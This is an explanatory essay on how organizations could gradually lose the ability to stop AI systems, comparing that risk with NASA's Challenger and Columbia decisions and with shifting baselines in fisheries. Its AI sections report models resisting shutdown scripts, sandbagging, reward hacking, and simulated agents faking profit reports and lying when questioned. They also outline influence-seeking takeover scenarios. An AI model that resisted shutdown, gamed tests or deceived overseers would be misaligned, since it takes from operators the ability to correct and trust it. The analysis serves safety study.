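# How organizations come to tolerate AI systems that resist control: normalization of deviance and shifting baselines

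## How the ability to stop AI systems could be lost in small steps

Oversight of an AI system is the human ability to see what the system is doing and to stop, correct or retrain it. This was fairly simple when most AI systems only produced text, pictures or predictions and a person decided what to do with them. Developers now also sell agents, in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser, a company's files or a payment account. An agent that goes wrong may delete a file or send money before anyone checks.

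People could lose oversight of AI systems gradually, although most scenarios describe a sudden event in which a very capable system escapes or seizes power. A company sees its system do something the designers said it should not do (an anomaly, whether or not it causes harm), finds that nothing bad followed, and carries on. The next anomaly is slightly larger, and the company compares it with the last one instead of with the original rule.

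Two processes first described outside computing could cause an organization to lose the ability to stop its AI systems without anyone deciding to give up control. In normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, a group sees a departure from its own standard, judges it acceptable, and makes it part of the standard for the next decision. In a shifting baseline, an idea from ecology, each observer compares the present only with recent conditions, so the reference point moves and a gradual decline goes unnoticed.

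### What it takes to stop a system

Lawmakers tend to think of stopping an AI system as a matter of having a switch. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that the switch is only one part of an institutional practice. Someone has to notice the behaviour, and someone with the authority and working means to halt it has to be willing to accept the consequences.

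An agent's drift from its task is hard to notice because each step can look sensible, leaving its supervisor no single act to react to. Monitoring software helps, and Perez cites an experiment in which an automated monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. But an operator has to install such a monitor and read its alerts, and outsiders usually see much less than the operator does. Of the thirty deployed agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, a public catalogue, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

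Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. This probably overstates how often stopping fails, since a system that someone halts before it does harm rarely produces a report. Where a stop was possible, what was missing depended on the harm. In most cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone had a practical way to intervene, but no one had a clear legal right to use it. For vehicles, robots and agents, what was missing was mostly technical. Authority can also end up with the wrong person. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

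An operator can stop an AI agent by conventional means, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. These work whatever the model emits, because a language model only emits text and a separate program turns that text into action. But the developer, the customer and the cloud company can each stop only part of a system, and stopping one part may leave scheduled tasks running in another. The controls can also be too coarse. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew the models from everyone.

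People avoid blunt stops because they are disruptive. Aviation rules require a pilot whose landing approach becomes unstable to abandon it, go around and try again. The pilot has the instruments, the authority and an aircraft that can do it, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Stopping AI systems is likely to become more disruptive as people hand over more work to them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". Christiano argued that by then people would have no other options, and almost everyone doing anything in the world (most of them machines) would oppose going back.

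Each of these abilities can weaken while the others stay intact. A bank might keep its off switch working but cut the staff who read the agent's logs. Or it might keep the staff but move so much work onto the agent that its branches would have to close if the agent were off for an afternoon. An auditor who tested only the switch would find nothing wrong in either case.

### When the system itself gets in the way

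The systems discussed so far, such as aircraft, are passive. An AI system can resist control, which here means getting around set limits, interfering with monitoring, or evading attempts to stop or correct it, whatever its motive.

An agent gets around a limit when it reaches a file, a network or a test score by a route its operators closed or never intended. A common form is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Agents can also interfere with monitoring by tampering with the evidence their overseers rely on. In one simulation that Perez describes, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data, and denied it when questioned. A model can also sandbag, or deliberately fail a test of its abilities, and so hide a skill that would have prevented its release.

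The third form, avoiding shutdown or correction, has the longest theoretical history. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the word *corrigible* for an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down on request in specified circumstances, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition matters because it is easy to make an agent obedient if it never does anything useful.

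The most comprehensive shutdown experiment so far shows why a model's motive is hard to determine. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

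Interpretations of this result differ. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the behaviour. Thorstad concludes that the models had conflicting orders and that the original study is weak evidence of anything worse. Perez stresses that most models in that study became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to take priority over the user's.

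Thorstad's reading seems better on motive, since a model bent on survival would be unlikely to stop resisting because someone clarified the wording. But effect matters more than motive here, because an operator cannot depend on a stop command that works only with the right phrasing in the right place. The operator loses the same ability whether the cause was confusion, a badly chosen reward or something like a goal. An innocent explanation also makes an anomaly easier to tolerate, and so easier to accept as normal. Motive still matters for the repair, because better instructions fix a misunderstanding but may do nothing about a system that is actively looking for gaps.

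None of this shows how common resistance is in ordinary use. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%. That was among the lowest rates for the kinds of misbehaviour the benchmark covered, and far below the rates in the high-pressure experiments.

### Continuous progress and gradual loss

Whether people have time to respond to weak resistance depends partly on how AI capability grows. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it "takeoff". Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that takeoff will be continuous, and that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI that is already transforming the world. The reasoning is mainly economic. Many people are trying to make AI useful, so a slightly worse version of any breakthrough system should arrive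 first and do much of the same work. The essay also makes a testable prediction that world output will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year.

Opponents of Christiano's view that AI will improve gradually point to chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have almost no technology. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas engineers do select AI for usefulness. This is a fair answer about usefulness, but it is less reassuring about resistance to control, because nobody is trying to make misbehavior increase gradually. Evasion could stay rare through years of steady improvement and then become common once it starts to succeed.

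Continuous progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than its neighbour. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, which the essay discusses, AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that there would be even less time to adapt if AI systems automate AI research.

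Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a continuous takeoff could go badly. In the first part, systems become extremely good at improving whatever people can measure. Automated law enforcement drives down complaints and raises the reported sense of security, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. People get richer for a while, informed observers disagree about whether things are going well, and there may never be a point when most people agree that something has gone wrong. In the second part, some systems come to seek influence, and they behave well as long as doing so brings them more of it. They lose that incentive once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A military leader who still has formal authority might then give an order and find that nothing happens.

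*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, argues that people could lose influence over society even if no AI system misbehaves. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems have never been able to run without human labour and thought. AI could remove that dependence and so weaken people's ability to steer, though living standards might rise throughout. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and the winners can spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion, so the loss of human influence spreads from the economy to politics and culture.

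Gradual disempowerment is broader than losing the ability to stop particular systems, and it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. The case for it rests more on plausible mechanisms than on measurement, and Kulveit and colleagues list indicators of human influence that people would still need to develop. It bears most directly on oversight through competition, which makes stopping an AI system more damaging each year for anyone who has to keep up with a rival.

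### The hopeful argument

Continuous progress also supports a more optimistic conclusion, namely that people will get to practise on small failures before they face large ones. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Resistance to control appears first in weak forms.
2. Weak resistance causes anomalies that are visible and survivable.
3. People notice these anomalies.
4. People read them as warnings.
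5. People act on them while they still can.

Researchers have watched models sabotage a shutdown script in experiments where no one was in danger, which is fair evidence that weak forms of resistance come first. Such behaviour may not stay visible, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts its operators would detect and may confine itself to the others. As Perez notes, a fall in the number of incidents could then mean either that systems are safer or that their failures are better hidden. *What failure looks like* adds that if developers become good at fixing small failures early, the medium-sized ones that might have alarmed the public may never occur.

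The remaining premises are about people and the organizations they work in. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) identifies organizational mechanisms that could make each of them false. People can fail to notice a problem because of structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from those who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. For example, a safety team may know about an anomaly that the executives who approve a release never hear about.

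People can draw the wrong lesson even from an anomaly that everyone knows about. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of AI deployed without catastrophe widens the implicit baseline for the next, so people come to treat survival as evidence of safety. Even a disaster might not help. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any warning would have to come from a comparatively weak system, and developers could treat it as a reason to hurry. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might answer that the world urgently needs a better AI for pandemic defence.

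Even a frightening incident may not lead developers to stop in time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. In simplified form, suppose leading is worth *a* − *D* and following is worth *b* − *D*, where *D* is the expected loss from disaster. An incident raises everyone's estimate of *D*, but the difference between leading and following is still *a* − *b*, so the incentive to race does not change. If each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the incident speeds up the race. The result depends on the assumptions that nearly all the value lies in winning and that the harm falls equally on both. Rules that make the responsible developer pay would make the harm unequal, and the paper allows that a severe enough incident might prompt governments to write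 them.

These mechanisms explain how the hopeful argument could fail, but not how often it does. Barkett and colleagues based their case on three disasters, including the *Challenger* launch, and they state that such cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Tests of AI models cannot be used for this either, because the rate depends on what organizations do after they see an anomaly. NASA left an unusually detailed record of its own response to one. It saw the same fault return on flight after flight and found reasons each time to keep launching.

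## Normalization of deviance: what Challenger and Columbia showed

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Engineers had first found a burnt seal in a booster joint in 1981, and NASA kept flying as such damage became more common.

Early press accounts blamed managers who broke rules in order to launch on time. Diane Vaughan's earlier work was on corporate misconduct and, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan expected to find more of it at NASA. The research led instead to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In a later summary of the book, Vaughan attributed the accident to "mistake, not misconduct". The book describes a cycle that NASA repeated for years:

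1. A test or a flight produced a signal of potential danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

What officials accepted in one round became the standard for the next. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, likens this to status quo bias, because people read possible warnings as consistent with what they already believe. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the engineers kept devising fixes for the problem, and that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

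### How burnt seals became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup for the first. Putty shielded both from the burning fuel. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard was therefore that the rings should have no damage.

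In a 1977 test, before the first flight, Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure, and the joint opened instead of closing as calculated. This widened the gap that the rings had to fill. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, expected significant problems, but Thiokol did not. One Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and drafted two memos of protest, the first warning of catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either.

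On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. No later flight returned with deeper damage to a primary O-ring in a joint between segments. Nobody reported the damage to the senior review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. In this first case, NASA went from the signal to the next launch without the intermediate steps of Vaughan's cycle.

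In December 1982, after further tests convinced Marshall's managers that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Program rules required a backup for such systems, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Many managers still assumed they had a backup. Glynn Lunney, who was involved in approving the waiver, testified that he had believed the backup ring would work except when the parts fit badly.

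In February 1984 two more joints came back damaged, and Thiokol began to predict how severe such damage could be. It calculated that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and it cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. Marshall concluded in its log that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". NASA approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. The erosion limit had moved from zero to 0.090 inches, with each step documented.

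Testing the rings also made the damage worse. Before launch, technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the two rings. The putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher-pressure air blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes focused hot gas into jets aimed at the ring. Inspectors found damage in the joints between segments after one of the first nine flights and after six of the next fifteen, which all had the 200-pound test. At the joints near the nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could cause holes, but they kept the higher pressure because it ensured that each joint really had passed the check.

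### Erosion as a safety margin

When managers considered whether *Challenger* was safe to fly, they noted that erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the depth at which an O-ring would fail, and they called this "a safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman rejected the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Engineers may build a bridge to bear three times its expected load in case of extra traffic or flawed steel. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint and could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

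The numbers behind the margin were also weak. Thiokol predicted erosion from a curve fitted to data, and Feynman noted that some measurements were twice the fitted value. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the margin was a factor of about two and a half. He based this on rings that had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, when the worst erosion between segments was 0.053 inches. A questioner pointed out that NASA had at first compared a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches with a tested limit of 0.095 in its flight reviews, which left a margin of about 5%.

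The prediction failed on a flight in April 1985. When Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from that flight, it found that gas had burned 0.171 inches from the primary ring and had damaged the backup too. The primary ring had never sealed, contrary to the model's assumption. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for this joint, it was also suspect for the joints between segments. Mulloy answered that the leak test on this joint had used only 100 pounds of pressure, so the putty had hidden a ring that could not seal, and that later nozzle joints were tested at higher pressure. This was a plausible explanation of one failure, and flights continued because of it, but it did not show that the model was right about the other joints.

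Feynman found a similar decline in the standards for the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have started with the civil aviation practice of certifying an engine for half the time that two test engines had run without failure, and counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After blades cracked in testing, NASA certified them for 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which the earliest crack had appeared. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, which made cracks a maintenance problem. Feynman allowed that this might be true. The engines and the boosters had different manufacturers and engineers, so the acceptance of O-ring damage was probably not one team's lapse.

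### The launch constraint of 1985

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Gas blew past primary rings in both boosters and blackened the grease behind them, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight. Thiokol concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable".

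Laboratory tests that spring gave more reason for concern. Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint's movement at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. A backup ring had little chance of sealing if it took more than a third of a second.

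After the discovery of the failed nozzle seal, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle in July 1985. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight. In practice it required only a discussion, whereas a tripwire is a limit written down before operation that requires a stated action, such as a halt, when something crosses it. Mulloy testified that a constraint meant checking whether the latest observations were within past experience, which by then included a ring that had never sealed. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

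Some of Thiokol's engineers no longer accepted this. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, warned the company's vice president for engineering that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a task force to find a solution, but in October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the erosion problem, although the task force was still looking for a fix. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before *Challenger* flew, Marshall's staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the closure an error, but because of it the constraint did not come up in *Challenger*'s flight review.

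Structural secrecy helps explain why senior managers did not step in. NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, in ascending order: the contractor, Marshall's project managers, the shuttle program manager in Houston, and headquarters. Reports lost detail as they moved up. An 18-page briefing to Marshall on the January 1985 damage listed temperature as a concern, but the one-page chart that went to headquarters did not mention it. Testimony to the Commission showed that neither the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of shuttle flights, knew about the launch constraint or its waivers. Aldrich later found that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so it had filed no anomaly reports about it.

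Structural secrecy is only a partial explanation, because headquarters received a detailed history of the damage at a briefing in August 1985. The Commission judged that history detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the managers from Marshall and Thiokol who gave the briefing also advised that it was safe to keep flying.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22°F overnight. Thiokol's engineers asked for a telephone conference with Marshall, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. The coldest flight so far had launched at that temperature, and it had also shown the worst leakage past a primary ring between segments. Even the people arguing for delay had set their limit at a temperature NASA had already accepted.

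Marshall's managers challenged the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that the next launch might have to wait until April. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked.

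Thiokol's team then left the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using sketches and photographs, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, the senior executive there, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching.

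NASA's reviews normally required the contractor to prove that its rocket was ready to fly. That night the burden of proof shifted to those who wanted to wait. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the Commission, adding that he had not realized this until days later. The evidence was too thin to prove either that the joint would hold in such cold or that it would fail, so whichever side had the burden of proof was going to lose.

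Production pressure, the push from schedules, budgets and competitors to keep operating, helped reverse the burden of proof. Thiokol also had a contract to protect, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give it to a competitor. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that Marshall's comments had little effect on his thinking, and no one at NASA ordered Thiokol to reconsider. But only a recommendation to wait met with demands for more data.

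The disagreement never reached the people responsible for the launch. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich later that night about rough seas that could stop ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. The Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of Thiokol's concern.

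### Temperature and hindsight

During the conference someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which suggested that cold was not the cause. The managers compared only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no clear pattern. The Commission also included the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 in 250.

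All four cold flights took place after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure, which could itself cause damage. But the test does not fully explain the link between cold and damage, because among the fifteen flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones.

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered to estimate how the chance of ring damage changed with temperature, and then how likely damage was to cause a catastrophic leak. They put the chance of catastrophe at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints, and at about 2% at 60°F. On these figures, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk to about a sixth. Even 2% was 2,000 times the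 estimate NASA's management gave Feynman, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle. The working engineers' estimate, about 1 in 100, was much closer.

The 13% figure is uncertain because *Challenger* launched at a temperature 22 degrees below that of any earlier flight, so the statisticians had to extend their curve well beyond the data. Under the usual rule that a launch must be shown to be safe, that uncertainty would have been a reason to wait.

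Such calculations also invite hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how foreseeable it was. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. It is easier to say what managers should have known after the accident has shown which part mattered. An investigator can then trace that part's history through a series of warnings and overlook the many other faults that NASA tolerated without losing a shuttle. L. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver, recalled that the booster had seemed one of the least worrying parts of the program.

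Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* describes how Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight bias by using documents of the time to reconstruct how people had made their decisions. Several of the warnings, including Ray's memos and Boisjoly's, were in writing before the accident and described the danger correctly. Hindsight weakens the claim that a reasonable manager would have foreseen disaster that morning, but it has much less effect on the claim that NASA's standard had moved, because its staff recorded each new limit as they adopted it.

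Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns outside NASA, in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. However, organizations that avoid disaster rarely open their records.

### Mistake, misconduct or power

On Vaughan's account, honest people in the same jobs with the same information would probably have made the same decisions. She was arguing against the idea that managers are "amoral calculators", who break a safety rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. If that idea were right, NASA could have prevented the accident by hiring more honest managers or punishing dishonest ones.

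Much of the evidence favours Vaughan. NASA had procedures for waiving its own rules, and its managers used them. Even Boisjoly testified to having had a "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". But Psych Safety goes too far when it says, in its summary of Vaughan's book, that no rules were broken. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program manager, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. The managers' testimony suggests that they thought the joint would hold, so the omission looks more like a failure to see the constraint as important than a decision to knowingly risk the crew's lives.

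The sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, objected that Vaughan understates managerial power. In his view, superiors overruled the engineers, who had not drifted into accepting the launch. The teleconference fits this view well. Lund changed his recommendation after a more senior executive told him to think like a manager, and nobody asked the engineers to vote. Russell was also following an instruction from higher up when he asked to close the erosion problem.

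Vaughan's account better explains the earlier years, when engineers themselves made many of the decisions to accept the risk. A Thiokol engineer wrote the 1982 justification for flying with only one dependable ring, and other engineers worked out how much erosion to allow. That history also gave managers their arguments the night before the launch. Mulloy could describe a temperature limit as a new demand because the shuttle had flown 24 times without one. But Marshall's managers had left Ray's objections unanswered in the 1970s, before any flight record could reassure them, so power mattered at the start as well as at the end.

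### Columbia's foam

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle to a fault it had come to accept. During *Columbia*'s launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

The original rules did not allow the tank to shed foam that could endanger the shuttle. They were written on the assumption that only tiny pieces of debris would hit the shuttle's heat shield. Debris damage on the first flight, in 1981, forced NASA to replace more than 300 of the shield's tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with pictures. The shuttle came back from an average flight with 143 dents in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

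Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramps, two wedges shaped by hand near the struts that joined the shuttle to the tank. The left ramp lost foam on at least seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to check, or about 10%. NASA missed two of these losses until the Board asked it to look again.

At first NASA logged foam loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant that someone had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. After the first known ramp loss, in 1983, staff closed the anomaly by saying they had repaired the tiles, without addressing why the foam had come off. By 1990 NASA was calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning it added to the repair work between flights. In 1992 two NASA offices closed their reports on the same ramp loss for different reasons. One acknowledged a danger by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and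 the other said foam loss was not a safety issue. The Board found that managers came to confuse these two classifications.

By 1993 NASA was also describing foam damage as "in-family", its term for a problem it had seen before, analysed and understood. Repeated foam loss made it easier to call the problem familiar. But the Board found that NASA still did not fully understand why foam came off, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. After an unusually damaging flight in 1997, engineers spent nine missions testing changes, and NASA then declared the foam loss "acceptable". The Board noted that the engineers had only brought foam loss back to its previous level. It quoted Vaughan's phrase, normalization of deviance, to describe the history of these decisions.

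### The strike of October 2002

The last warning before *Columbia* came on 7 October 2002, when a piece of the left ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches hit one of *Atlantis*'s boosters and gouged its insulation. The group that analysed launch pictures recommended classing this as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier ramp loss that it knew of. A board of senior shuttle managers declined and instead gave the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause by December. That deadline then slipped until after *Columbia*'s planned return, so NASA scheduled two flights before it expected an answer.

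The managers cleared the first of those flights at a review on 31 October. The case for flying, set out on a briefing slide, was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that experienced staff did the work, and that a loss was no more or less likely than before. The Board pointed out that the last argument could equally mean that a loss was just as likely as before. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the area would not shed foam. It had counted only the flights since the last loss it knew of, which left out three earlier losses, and had treated the left ramp as no more likely to fail than the right, although no one had ever seen the right ramp lose foam.

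Program rules required a discussion of unresolved In-Flight Anomalies before a launch, but not of unresolved actions. Because the October strike had been labeled an action, *Columbia*'s flight review did not cover it.

Schedule pressure gave NASA a reason to avoid delays. It had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004, and was in effect on probation with the White House and Congress over the station's costs. Meeting the date required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. Some senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed. The Board agreed with the workforce and concluded that the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision about the October strike.

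### The pictures nobody took

Photo analysts confirmed the foam strike on *Columbia* soon after launch and e-mailed film clips around NASA and its contractors. They could not tell from the film how badly it had damaged the wing. NASA could have asked the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Spaceflight Now reports that the Board counted three requests for such pictures from engineers or managers, and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. The first request went to Wayne Hale, a manager who knew the process and agreed to look into it.

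Program managers neither obtained the pictures nor had the crew inspect the wing. The Board wrote that management's belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle and the need to keep to the schedule outweighed the engineers' concerns. Without pictures, the engineers had no direct evidence to challenge that belief. Managers also assumed that nothing could be done for the crew if the damage was serious, so checking for it seemed pointless. The Board, however, described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home.

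Hindsight is a problem here too. In 1990 two outside researchers, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback, estimated the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight and attributed roughly 40% of that risk to debris. A manager who trusted this estimate could reasonably have considered other dangers more urgent. But the study covered tiles, and the foam that doomed *Columbia* hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. A low average risk was also a poor reason not to look for damage once a large piece of foam had struck.

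### Why the reforms after Challenger did not prevent it

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joint and reorganized its safety staff. The new joint worked, but NASA made decisions about the foam, a different fault in a different part, in much the same way as before. Aldrich had cited foam to the *Challenger* commission as an example of how well the program managed risk. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the Board found that before both accidents NASA had failed to analyse trends or obtain pictures, and that people had not voiced their concerns.

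In 1986 the Commission found that NASA had let serious problems drop out of its reporting system by tracking only the anomalies outside past experience. NASA kept this kind of filter despite the warning, and the "in-family" label could make foam problems drop out in the same way. The Board added that NASA had a process for updating its hazard analysis after a design change, but not after an anomaly.

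Including safety officials in the decision was not enough either. They were absent from the *Challenger* teleconference, but they took part in the October 2002 review, where their office supplied the 99% estimate and the head of safety examined the case for flying. Participants in that review changed the official description of foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", which was more honest, but then approved the launch with no change to the tank.

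Budget cuts and reorganizations in the 1990s made it harder to maintain the caution that followed *Challenger*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked these changes to staff reductions, unclear lines of authority and a drive for efficiency. It concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the *Columbia* accident as the foam.

NASA had reacted very differently to a debris strike in December 1988, on the second flight after *Challenger*. Once analysts spotted the strike on film, Mission Control told *Atlantis*'s crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The shuttle landed with 707 dents and a missing tile, and its commander later said a thick aluminium plate under the gap may have been all that prevented a burn-through. *Columbia* carried no robotic arm in 2003, but the military could still have photographed the shuttle. The Board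 attributed the difference in NASA's reactions to a lack of institutional memory.

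## Shifting baselines: how the standard of comparison moves

NASA's standard for O-ring damage moved because people approved each change. A standard can also move without approval, when the people who knew the earlier conditions leave or forget them.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this process in 1995, in an essay called *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists take the stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. Stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as normal. Each generation sees only its own part of the decline and may set recovery targets that its predecessors would have thought far too low.

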